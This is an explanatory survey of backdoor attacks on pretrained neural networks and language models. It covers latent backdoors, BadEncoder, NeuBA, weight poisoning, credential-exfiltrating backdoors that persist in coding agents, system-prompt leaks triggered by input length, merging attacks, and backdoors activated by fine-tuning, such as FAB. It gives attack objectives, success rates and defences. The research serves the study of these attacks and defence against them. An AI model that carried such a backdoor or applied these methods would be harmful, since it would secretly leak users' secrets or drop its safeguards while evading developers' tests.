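A latent backdoor pairs a reusable trigger with a class the attacker chooses, one that the pretrained model lacks but a developer may add later. The slides for Yao, Li and colleagues' talk *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* give the example of a student whose department plans to install face recognition the following year. She wants the system to mistake her for her supervisor so that she can approve her own thesis. The public model that the department will start from doesn't recognise the supervisor, so it has no label for her to attack yet.

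Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, describe how such an attacker would proceed. She collects photographs of the supervisor and of other people, and retrains the public model with the supervisor as an extra class. She designs a small trigger pattern that makes the model's features for an image resemble its features for the supervisor's face. She then trains the model to strengthen that resemblance at a layer she expects developers to freeze. Finally, she restores the original last layer, which removes the supervisor's class, and releases the model with the usual advice about which layers to freeze.

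The training step minimises, over all the photographs she has collected,

$$J(\theta; x, y) = \ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(T_K(x_\Delta),\, \phi\big).$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a photograph and y is its correct label. The first term, ℓ, is the ordinary training loss, which grows when the model's answer F_θ(x) is wrong, so minimising it keeps the model accurate. In the second term, x_Δ is the same photograph with the trigger added, T_K(x_Δ) is its representation at layer K, and φ is the average representation of the supervisor's photographs at that layer. D is the mean squared difference between T_K(x_Δ) and φ. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to matching these representations relative to ordinary accuracy.

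If the developer freezes the first K layers, the backdoor survives because the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for a stranger's photograph containing the trigger as for a photograph of the supervisor. Wang, Yao and colleagues' altered images worked for the same reason in 2018, but their attack altered each image to suit the model. Here the attacker alters the model once, so that the same trigger works on any image. The developer completes the backdoor by adding the supervisor as a class and training on her real photographs.

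Yao and colleagues tested four task changes: from the digits 0–4 to 5–9, from German to US traffic signs, from celebrities to 65 other public figures, and from faces to irises. The trigger covered 4% of the image. The developer froze every layer up to the one that held the backdoor.

| Downstream task | Success with several target images | Success with one target image | Clean accuracy, tampered model | Clean accuracy, honest model |
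|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The tampered models in the table come from the attack with several images, which used 45 to 50 images of the target, or three for irises. Three of the models lost no accuracy, but the face model lost 5.6 points, which is not negligible. Still, a developer would notice the loss only by comparing the model with an untampered one, and few would have a reason to train both.

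The trigger needed careful design. On traffic signs, 100 randomly generated patterns all gave success rates below 20%.

### Tests with real photographs

In the tests above, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the developer's. Yao and colleagues then repeated the attack with pictures that a real attacker could get. With smartphone photographs of US stop signs, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and with a single photograph it succeeded 67.1% of the time. For an iris system trained on eight volunteers, they cropped the target's eyes from headshots found online. That attack succeeded 90.8% of the time with five images and 77.1% with one.

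An attacker who wants to impersonate a future president doesn't know who will win, but can prepare triggers for several candidates. In the politicians test, which used headshots from the web, a backdoor for one politician succeeded 99.8% of the time. The success rate stayed close to 100% when one model had backdoors for up to three politicians, and fell to 60% for nine.

These tests used realistic photographs of the target, but the researchers added the trigger digitally, so the results don't show that a printed sticker would work when photographed. In 2017, Gu and colleagues put a real Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. However, they tested the original US model, before any transfer learning.

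### Four defences against latent backdoors

Yao and colleagues tried four defences on the face model, including Neural Cleanse. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that would make the model assign every image to that label, and it treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. It can't search for the target label in the pretrained model, which doesn't have one. On the fine-tuned model, it produced a pattern very different from the real trigger. The researchers suspect it fails because it searches from the image all the way to the final label, whereas the attacker's manipulation ends at an intermediate layer.

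Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean images and then retrains the rest. The attack began to weaken once a quarter of the neurons were removed, but by the time the defence worked, accuracy on ordinary faces had fallen below 11.5%. Blurring each input did somewhat better, but bringing the attack success rate (ASR) below 20% also reduced accuracy to below 65%.

Training more layers was the only defence that worked. The backdoor was at layer 14 of 16, and the ASR fell from 100% to 0% once fine-tuning included the layers that carried it. A developer doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so the safest option is to retrain them all. With little data, this can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did for Wang, Yao and colleagues' face model in 2018. A compromise is to estimate the earliest layer at which an attacker could plant a backdoor and retrain from there. In all four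 tasks, the attack became much less effective when the researchers moved it earlier than the last convolutional layer or the first layer after it. They thought an attacker with more data and computing power might overcome this.

Full fine-tuning removed this backdoor completely, but Ji and colleagues' attack survived it, even though both face experiments began with a 16-layer network trained on the same celebrity photographs. One possible reason is that a latent trigger has to override everything else in the picture, while Ji and colleagues targeted only one image, which may need changes that training on other images rarely undoes. The datasets and training also differed, so this remains a guess.

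### Attacking several tasks through one encoder

A latent backdoor requires labelled images similar to those in the developer's task. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, removed this requirement for image encoders that learn without labels. The attacker needs a set of unlabelled images and at least one reference image of the target class, such as a picture of a truck from the web. Starting with a clean encoder f, the attacker trains an altered encoder f′ to minimise

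$$-\,s\big(f'(x_\Delta), f'(r)\big) \;-\; \lambda_1\, s\big(f'(r), f(r)\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\, s\big(f'(x), f(x)\big),$$

averaged over the unlabelled images x. Here r is the reference image, x_Δ is x with the trigger, and s is the cosine similarity of two representations. The first term makes marked images look like the truck to the encoder. The second keeps the truck where the clean encoder put it, so that the developer's classifier will still call it a truck. The third preserves the representations of ordinary images.

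All three terms were necessary. The full attack succeeded 99.73% of the time on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The rate dropped to 59.15% without the second term, and to 9.09% without the third, because the encoder became so poor that the classifier misclassified the reference image.

Across six combinations of pretraining data and downstream task, the attack success rate ranged from 95.04% to 99.73%, and the loss in clean accuracy was mostly within one percentage point. The success rates include images that already belonged to the target class. On house numbers, a model without the backdoor predicted the attacker's target digit for 37.53% or 46.11% of marked images, depending on its pretraining data, because that digit was the most common. The attack raised those rates to 99.14% and 97.64%, respectively.

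One altered encoder can serve several tasks, with a different trigger for each. When Jia and colleagues attacked traffic signs, house numbers and STL10 together, the attack success rates were 93.35%, 100% and 100% respectively. The attack can also work when the unlabelled images don't resemble the pretraining data. With photographs of food, success rates were between 84.80% and 98.15%.

The attack also worked on encoders released by Google and OpenAI. With OpenAI's CLIP, a developer can classify images without training a classifier, by picking the written description, such as "a photo of a truck", that best matches each image. The backdoor succeeded in at least 99.82% of these cases. This result matters most for STL10, where the tampered classifier got 92.80% of ordinary images right. On house numbers, even the untampered classifier was right only 11.73% of the time, which is too low for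 practical use.

Success depends on whether the developer's classifier recognises the reference image, which the attacker can't check in advance. When three truck photographs from the web were each used alone, the attack's success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. An attacker can reduce this risk by using all three together, which gave 99.24%. A bigger limitation is that the developer in these tests froze the encoder and trained only a classifier on top.

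Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all three classifiers tested. Another detector, MNTD, which learns from examples of clean and tampered models, did no better than guessing on the classifiers and was right 52% of the time on the encoders. PatchGuard, a defence against visible patches, reduced the attack success rate to between 46% and 60% but could not guarantee a correct answer for any image.

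### Backdoors without a known task

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack, NeuBA, that also removes the need for a target class. The attacker picks an arbitrary list of numbers and adds a term to the ordinary pretraining objective that trains the model to produce this list as its representation of any input with a certain trigger. This requires no examples from the downstream task. For language models, the triggers are rare tokens (tokens are the words or symbols into which the model divides text).

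The attacker doesn't know which label a trigger will produce, because the developer's new classifier starts from random weights and the same trigger can lead to "spam" after one training run and "not spam" after another. The attacker therefore plants several triggers with widely separated representations and tries each on the finished product. If a classifier had two labels and each of six triggers were independently equally likely to produce either one, all six would give the same label in only one of every 32 training runs on average.

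The developer in these tests trained the whole model. On sentiment, toxic language and spam, NeuBA's success rate was between 91.9% and 100% for BERT and between 96.7% and 100% for RoBERTa, two language models widely used for classifying text. It was 100% for both image models in the main tests. These are averages over five training runs, counting the best trigger for each label. Individual runs varied more. For the label "not toxic", BERT's average of 91.92% had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Rezaei and Liu's attack, which uses the public model without changing it, never exceeded 30.4% on the language models, so tampering gave the attacker a large advantage.

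Rare triggers are more likely to survive fine-tuning. If a token appears in the developer's own data, fine-tuning directly changes the model's response to it, and in the spam task such triggers had an average success rate below 20%. Training with larger steps also weakened the backdoor in BERT, though it could reduce ordinary accuracy too. In an image model with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, every trigger led to the same class in two of the three tasks, so the attacker could not produce the other one. The chance of one in 32 is therefore too optimistic when something pushes all the triggers in the same direction.

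Pruning worked better here than against latent backdoors. In BERT, it reduced the attack's success rate to 12.5% or less for five of the six labels, and to 44.6% for the sixth, with little loss of accuracy. In an image model, the success rate still ranged from 0.6% to 82.1%, and accuracy at telling cats from dogs fell from 96.1% to 91.0%. An attacker can also prepare for pruning. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that builds the backdoor from neurons that pruning is likely to keep and fine-tuning is unlikely to change much.

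### What each attacker must know

| Attack | What the attacker needs from the new task | Layers the developer trained | What the attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Nothing | The last three | More errors on marked images |
| Model reuse | The input to attack and a reference image or recording | All | A chosen answer for that input |
| Latent backdoor | Images of the target and of similar non-targets, and a good guess at the frozen layers | Only those above the backdoor | A chosen answer for any marked image |
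| BadEncoder | At least one usable reference image for each target class | Only the new classifier | A chosen answer for any marked image, in several tasks |
| NeuBA | Nothing before release | All | An answer that the attacker discovers by trying triggers |

An attacker who knows less about the target before releasing the model has to find out more afterwards. With a latent backdoor, the attacker can, in principle, succeed against the finished system in a single attempt. With NeuBA, the attacker needs access to the deployed model and enough queries to learn what each trigger does, and a login system might log or block those queries. Six triggers can also produce at most six different outputs. That is plenty for a spam filter, but to impersonate one particular employee among hundreds, an attacker would probably need a latent backdoor or BadEncoder, and a photograph of that person.

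## How much further training does a planted backdoor survive?

Some planted backdoors survive thousands of further training steps, while others disappear after one round of fine-tuning on clean data. The latent backdoor stopped working once the developer retrained the layers that carried it, but NeuBA still worked after the developer retrained the whole model. Survival depends largely on which weights the developer's training changes and whether those changes happen to weaken the backdoor. An attacker can also design a backdoor to withstand further training, which greatly improved its survival in several tests.

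### The effect of a single training step

A short calculation shows when ordinary training weakens a backdoor. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output in response to the trigger. For a single input, it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that output. The gradient of this loss, G_bd, is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The developer's ordinary training has its own loss, L_cl, with gradient G_cl. Each training step moves the weights θ a small distance against that gradient:

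$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{cl},$$

where η is the step size. When weights change slightly, a loss changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient and the change in the weights (multiply matching entries and add the results). For the backdoor loss, this gives

$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) + G_{bd}\cdot(\theta' - \theta) = L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}\cdot G_{cl}.$$

If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, even though the developer's data never contains the trigger.

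For example, a model might have two weights, a step size of 0.1 and a backdoor gradient of (2, −1). The backdoor loss is 0.2, so the model gives the attacker's output a probability of 82%. If the ordinary gradient is (−1, 2), the inner product is −2 − 2 = −4. The backdoor loss rises by 0.4 to 0.6, and the probability falls to 55%. If the ordinary gradient is (1, 1), the inner product is 2 − 1 = 1. The loss falls to 0.1 and the probability rises to 90%. If the ordinary gradient is (1, 2), the inner product is zero and the loss stays at 0.2.

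The starting loss matters too. A model that always picks its most probable output will keep giving the attacker's output until another becomes more probable. If the attacker's output starts at 99%, a rise of 0.4 in the loss lowers it to 66%, which still makes it the top choice. If it starts at 60%, the same rise lowers it to 40%, and it may no longer be the top choice. This calculation covers only one small step, and it can't predict the result of thousands because both gradients change as the weights move.

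### Preparing a backdoor for fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, derived the same inner product and used it to attack BERT. Their attacker minimises

$$L_{bd}(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; -\,G_{bd}\cdot G_{cl}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty that applies only when the two gradients conflict, and λ sets its strength. The attacker therefore looks for weights at which the backdoor works and the developer's next training step won't undo it. Without the developer's data, the attacker estimates G_cl from a public dataset for a similar task.

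They combined this penalty with a second technique that uses rare trigger words, which fine-tuning hardly affects. Before training the backdoor, the attacker replaces each trigger word's representation with the average representation of ten words typical of the target class, such as words of praise.

In the main sentiment test, the combined method made the fine-tuned model call negative sentences positive 100% of the time, whichever dataset the attacker had used. Simply training on poisoned examples often worked as well, so we can learn little from this test about the value of the preparation. In a harsher test, where the developer used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the simple backdoor succeeded between 10.3% and 39.5% of the time, and the prepared one between 50.0% and 63.1%. Spam detection was harder to attack, and the prepared backdoor got only 57.8% of spam past the filter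 even when the attacker used the developer's own dataset. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam are so obvious that a trigger word has trouble outweighing them.

### Backdoors in coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through the two training stages developers commonly use to turn a language model into a software agent. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate records of successfully completed tasks. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The trigger was a comment in code the agent read, and the attacker wanted the agent to upload a file of passwords and keys to an outside server.

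The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had none of the developer's data, and their datasets shared no coding tasks. The researchers tested Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights (3B, 7B and 30B). They gave each model 100 partly completed coding sessions containing the trigger and counted how often its next action was the upload. Before the developer's training, the simple backdoor succeeded every time on all three models.

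| Model | Simple backdoor, after supervised fine-tuning | Simple backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after supervised fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the session, the success rate of the simple backdoor in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and that of the prepared backdoor in the 7B model rose from 34% to 42%. With 100 sessions, these increases amount to six and eight sessions, and the researchers say they have not resolved whether the increases would recur.

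Reinforcement learning may do little to remove the backdoor because its reward depended only on how well the agent fixed the software. If the trigger never appears in training, the agent never loses reward for obeying it. The updates were also much smaller and fewer, with a hundredth of the learning rate used in supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps instead of 3,000.

To prepare the longer-lasting backdoor, the attacker trains a small adapter on the already backdoored model and merges it into the weights before release. The training makes the attacker's output more probable while keeping ordinary behaviour intact, and it also tries to make the two gradients agree. Calculating how to change an inner product of gradients is expensive, so Zhan and colleagues used a shortcut. They take a small imaginary step of length ε in the direction that strengthens the backdoor and measure the ordinary loss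 there:

$$L_{cl}\Big(\theta - \varepsilon \frac{G_{bd}}{\lVert G_{bd}\rVert}\Big) \approx L_{cl}(\theta) - \varepsilon\, C, \qquad C = \frac{G_{bd}\cdot G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd}\rVert}.$$

The lower the ordinary loss after the imaginary step, the higher the compatibility, C. When C is higher, ordinary training tends to move the model towards the backdoor. Preparation changed C from negative to positive in all three models, for example from −0.079 to +0.016 in the 7B model.

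A backdoor's strength and compatibility both seem to affect whether it survives. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after supervised fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. When the researchers removed the term for strength from the attacker's objective, only 5% of attacks on the 7B model succeeded after fine-tuning, fewer than with the simple backdoor. When they removed the term for compatibility, the released model attempted the upload in 99% of sessions that had no trigger, and fine-tuning then removed the behaviour entirely. This result doesn't isolate the effect of compatibility, because a backdoor that fires in almost every session conflicts with the developer's examples.

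The 7B result is the most worrying, because the agent with the prepared backdoor and the agent with the simple one each solved 9.0% of a standard set of software problems after all the training. The 30B result is less realistic, because planting the backdoor cut that model's score from 33.7% to 6.7% and the developer's training didn't restore it. A developer who knew the original model's score would probably have rejected the tampered one.

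### Longer training and low success rates

Continuing to train the 7B model on the same data barely weakened the simple backdoor, whose success rate fell from 20% to 17% after about 3,100 more steps. Switching to tasks the model hadn't seen brought the rate down to 2% after another 3,100 steps. The old data probably had little effect because a model that already fits its training data has a small ordinary gradient, so each step moves the weights very little. But the new data also consisted of failed attempts at the tasks, and Zhan and colleagues ran the comparison on the old data for only 800 steps, so the novelty of the tasks may not fully explain the drop.

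Even a 2% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can place the trigger in many files. If each encounter independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n encounters would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64% for 50 encounters and 87% for 100. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because the tests used each model's most probable output. Repeating an identical session would give the same result, so the attacker would need varied sessions. But a single success may do lasting harm, because the attacker keeps the stolen passwords. A low success rate also makes the backdoor harder to find. Under the same assumption, even a tester who knew the trigger and tried it 50 times would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

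### Agents that kept almost the whole backdoor

Other agents kept much more of the backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that leaked a user's information, then fine-tuned the models on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in customer-service tasks and 100% of the time in web browsing. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on clean customer-service tasks raised the agent's success rate on those tasks from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The researchers give the same explanation as for the coding agents, that rewarding an agent for finishing a task doesn't discourage a leak that doesn't interfere with it.

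These rates may differ from the coding agents' 7% to 20% partly because the two teams counted successes differently. Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked the information at any point in a task, which can take many steps, while Zhan and colleagues counted only the next action. The developer's data also differed. For web browsing, it came from the same collection the attacker had used, with the poisoned examples removed. The model had already learned most of what it could from that data, so further training on it may have changed little, as when the coding agent continued training on its old data.

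According to Zhan and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors for writing insecure code survived reinforcement learning. The training rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one setup, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable. This training was meant to make the model safer, whereas the later agent studies rewarded only task performance.

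### Choosing a trigger that lasts

An attacker can also look for compatibility in the trigger instead of the weights. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes P-Trojan, an attack that searches for a token sequence whose backdoor gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of an ordinary task. To keep the search manageable, it compares gradients at the output of the model's last layer, not across all the weights. The backdoor made the model refuse to answer a sentiment question.

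In the smallest of three models, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.20 with an ordinary trigger, and the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after the developer fine-tuned the model on clean sentiment data. With P-Trojan's trigger, the similarity was 0.60 and the success rate stayed at 100%. In the two larger models, the ordinary trigger's success rate fell from 46% to 0% and from 87% to 4%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100% in both.

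The developer then trained the models on mathematics and programming, and P-Trojan still succeeded at least 99% of the time. But the developer had mixed clean sentiment data into this second round so that the models wouldn't forget the original task. When Cui and colleagues left that data out for one model, its accuracy on sentiment fell to 81% and the attack's success rate fell to 67%. Because the trigger's gradient aligns with the sentiment task's, training on that task also helps maintain the backdoor.

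All three models were small, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. Zhan and colleagues tried P-Trojan on their 7B coding agent, using an earlier split of the data in which the attacker's and developer's sets partly overlapped. P-Trojan's trigger raised the success rate after supervised fine-tuning from 40% to 52%, compared with 80% for their own method. Using both methods raised it to 100%.

### Hiding a backdoor in weights that barely move

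The inner product adds up contributions from every weight, so a weight that ordinary training doesn't change contributes nothing to it. Latent backdoors rely on the extreme case, frozen layers, whose weights don't change at all. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They looked for parts that hardly change even when the developer is free to train them. Fine-tuning changed the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces movements and the part that reads the robot's own position.

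Their attack, INFUSE, trains the backdoor into only the stable parts of the model and freezes the rest. The trigger is an everyday object in the scene. After the developer fine-tuned one such model, OpenVLA, on clean data, the attack's average success rate across four groups of simulated tasks was 95.3%. The rate was 42.2% when the researchers trained the backdoor into every part of the model, and 10.8% when they used only the fast-changing parts. The model and the later training were the same in all three cases, which is strong evidence that the backdoor's location affects how well it survives.

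Unlike the other success rates, this one measures task failure, which is easier to cause than a particular harmful movement. Zhou and colleagues calculated it from how much the trigger reduced the robot's success at its task, with a deduction if the tampered model also did worse without the trigger. On a real robot arm, the average attack success rate was 79.8%, but even the untampered model completed only 29.3% of those tasks. In one of them, covering an object with a towel, the tampered robot succeeded 23% of the time without the trigger and 6% with it.

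### How closely the tasks resemble each other

A change of task can weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger, so the text itself contained nothing suspicious. When the input was long enough, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The researchers planted this behaviour using programming data, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model that started without the backdoor.

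Fine-tuning on a similar task can either weaken a backdoor or help preserve it. In Cui and colleagues' larger models, fine-tuning on clean sentiment data nearly destroyed the ordinary triggers but helped preserve those designed to agree with that data. The first-order account is consistent with both results, since similar tasks can produce large gradients that either conflict with the backdoor or support it.

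The attacker does seem to benefit from having data similar to the developer's. With the earlier, partly overlapping data, Zhan and colleagues' simple backdoor still succeeded 49% of the time in the 3B model and 40% in the 7B model after supervised fine-tuning. When the attacker's and developer's data shared no tasks, those rates were 8% and 20%. The amount of poisoned data also differed slightly, so overlap may not explain the whole gap.

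### Adapters and merged models

A small adapter can hold a backdoor. When Wen and colleagues planted the length trigger in a news classifier, the backdoor succeeded 96.88% of the time with full fine-tuning and 100% of the time with LoRA adapters of three different sizes. A clean model gave the attacker's chosen topic 25% of the time, because there were only four topics. Loading such an adapter at full strength preserves the backdoor as the attacker trained it, but combining the adapter with other people's work may weaken the backdoor.

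Model merging combines several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model without any further training. For each one, the person doing the merging subtracts the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights. They then add a fraction of each difference back to the pretrained model:

$$\theta_{merged} = \theta_{pre} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{pre}).$$

The fraction λ is often about 0.3, so when an attacker contributes one of the models, the merged model includes only part of their change. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary backdoors in image classifiers succeeded nearly 100% of the time before merging and less than 20% afterwards.

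They traced this failure to the representation of an image with the trigger, which moves gradually towards the target class as λ increases. In a simplified example, the clean model represents the image at 0, the backdoored model represents it at 1, and the classifier gives the attacker's answer above 0.5. With λ at 0.3, the image reaches only about 0.3 and the attack fails. If the trigger alone pushes the image to 0.6 in the clean model, the merged model places it at about 0.72 at the same λ, and the attack works for any λ between 0 and 1.

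BadMerging follows this reasoning. The attacker first designs a trigger that already pushes images towards the target class in the clean pretrained model, then trains the backdoor with that trigger. The real boundary of a class is curved, so a point between two points inside it may still fall outside. The attacker therefore also trains on blends of the clean and backdoored representations. By contributing just one model, the attacker achieved a success rate above 90% with various merging methods. The other contributors' changes interfered little because changes learned for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.042.

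The attack can even target a task that someone else contributes. With only a few pictures of stop signs, an attacker who supplies a classifier of everyday objects could make the merged model mistake other traffic signs for stop signs. Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers built on models like CLIP, so their figures don't show how well the method would work on language models.

For language models, *LoRATK* (2024) merged a backdoored programming adapter with a clean mathematics adapter. A backdoor affecting the content of the model's answers still worked 55% of the time, compared with 0% when both adapters were clean. Merging therefore can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, even though it defeated ordinary backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers.

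## Can a model behave well until someone fine-tunes it?

Yes, researchers have built language models and image encoders that behave normally when released and misbehave after someone fine-tunes them on harmless data. The backdoors in the previous section already worked in the released model, so a tester who happened on the trigger could have set them off. The attacker had to keep them working through the developer's training. In a fine-tuning-activated attack, even the right trigger has no effect until the developer fine-tunes the model, so ordinary tests of the released model's behaviour don't reveal the attack.

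A model can behave well until someone fine-tunes it because, as the previous section's calculation shows, ordinary training lowers the backdoor loss whenever the two gradients agree. For this attack, the loss must start high, so that the trigger has little effect, and fall as the developer trains the model. Suppose the released model gives the attacker's output a probability of 1%, which is a loss of 4.6. If each step lowered the loss by 0.04, a hundred steps would bring it to 0.6 and raise the probability to 55%. The gradients change during training, so the attacker needs them to agree throughout.

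### Hibernated backdoors

A latent backdoor is already dormant in one sense, because the released model lacks the target class, but it fails if the developer retrains the layers that carry it. *Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes that weakness. The attacker repeats three steps. The first trains the model on clean images as usual. The second adjusts the weights so that the gradients from clean images carry as much information as possible about the gradients from images with the trigger. The third trains the model to label images with the trigger correctly, which makes the backdoor dormant.

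The second step maximises mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Two gradients can have high mutual information without pointing the same way, so the theory doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will activate the backdoor, though it did in the tests. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate was 0.16% at release and 98.22% after fine-tuning on 100 clean images. On three other sets of images, it reached between 90% and 99%. The attack assumes that the attacker can collect data much like the developer's. In the digit test, the attacker's and developer's data came from the same collection, and the task stayed the same.

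A careful firm might check for a backdoor by fine-tuning a copy of the model and testing it. Ning and colleagues therefore made a version whose backdoor activates only when the model is fine-tuned on a particular kind of data, such as digits with a white border. Fine-tuning on ordinary digits left the attack success rate at 0.44%, while fine-tuning on bordered digits raised it to 99.84%. When 40% of the digits had borders, the rate was only 4.97%. A firm could fine-tune such a model on its own data, find nothing wrong and sell it to a customer whose data would activate the backdoor.

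### FAB: simulating the developer's training

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, brought the idea to language models with an attack called FAB, short for Finetuning-activated Adversarial Behaviors. The attacker doesn't have the developer's data and instead simulates the developer's training. At each step, the attacker copies the model, briefly fine-tunes the copy on a general-purpose dataset, and measures how close the copy comes to the unwanted behaviour. The attacker then adjusts the original to bring its future copies closer. The full objective is to minimise

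$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta, \theta_{clean}) \;+\; \lambda_2\, L_{adv}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big) \;+\; \lambda_3\, L_{adv}(\theta + \varepsilon).$$

Here θ stands for the weights the attacker will release, and L_adv is low when a model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The first term keeps the released model close to a clean one by penalising KL, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. This keeps the released model's answers harmless and its general ability mostly intact. In the second term, ft(θ) is the model after simulated fine-tuning, so this term rewards bad behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning. The third term adds random noise ε to the weights and rewards bad behaviour there too, which prepares the model for kinds of training that the simulation left out.

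Calculating the exact gradient of the second term would mean tracking how every fine-tuned weight depends on every starting weight. Gloaguen and colleagues avoid this with a common shortcut. They work out which change to the weights would make the fine-tuned copy behave worse, then apply the same change to the original model.

In the main test, the attacker wanted the model to advertise a fast-food chain by naming it in answers to unrelated questions. The table shows the share of answers that named the chain before and after the developer fine-tuned the whole model on each of four public datasets.

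| Model | At release | After general instructions (Alpaca) | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion weights | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |

Untampered versions of both models never exceeded 0.1%, so the advertising didn't come from the developer's data. A developer who fine-tuned Phi-2 on mathematics and then tested only its mathematics could easily have missed it.

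The advertising barely appeared after training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday questions and answers. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that such data directly teaches the model to answer without advertising. But Alpaca was also the dataset in the attacker's simulation. When the researchers simulated with each of the other three datasets instead, the attack was again weakest when the developer trained on the same dataset. They don't explain this pattern, but it means that an attacker gains nothing by guessing the developer's dataset correctly.

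FAB could also remove a model's safeguards. A tampered Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 3.1% of harmful requests at release, slightly less than the untampered model's 4.4%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it complied with 94.7%. Fine-tuning also weakens the safeguards of untampered models, but the untampered Llama complied with only 24.2% after the same training. A third version of the attack, designed to make models refuse harmless questions, was much less effective, with refusals reaching 25.2% at most. Most fine-tuning data teaches a model to answer, which works against this behaviour.

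### FAB's costs and limits

The advertising version of Phi-2 lost some general ability. Its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 66.5%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 39.9% to 35.4%. Gloaguen and colleagues call the effect on benchmarks small, but a loss of nearly ten points could put off a developer comparing models. An attacker can compensate by offering an ability that few models have. The researchers built a tampered model that scored 0.48 on a test of Galician, against 0.42 for their ordinary baseline. It advertised in 1.4% of its answers at release and in 92.3% after fine-tuning on medical questions.

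The attack is also more sensitive to the developer's training settings than the researchers' description of it as robust suggests. In repeated tests on the smaller Llama model, fine-tuning on medical questions produced advertising in 43.6% of answers on average. With LoRA adapters, the rate was 8.8% on medical questions and below 4% on the other two datasets. Doubling the learning rate, or cutting it to a fifth or a tenth, kept advertising below 5% on all three datasets. The attack worked best at settings close to the defaults of a popular training library, so a developer who kept those defaults would have been the most exposed. Longer training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. After five times as many steps, the rate was still 31.1% on medical questions, though it fell from 26.1% to 8.2% on mathematics.

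Other changes to the weights can trigger the behaviour as well as fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the released weights produced advertising in up to 99.1% of answers, and compressing each weight to 4 bits produced it in 91.8%. The released model therefore seems to behave well only while its weights stay within a small region, and many kinds of change push them out of it. This would explain why such different datasets had the same effect. A developer who suspects a model can also run a simple test by disturbing its weights and seeing how it behaves.

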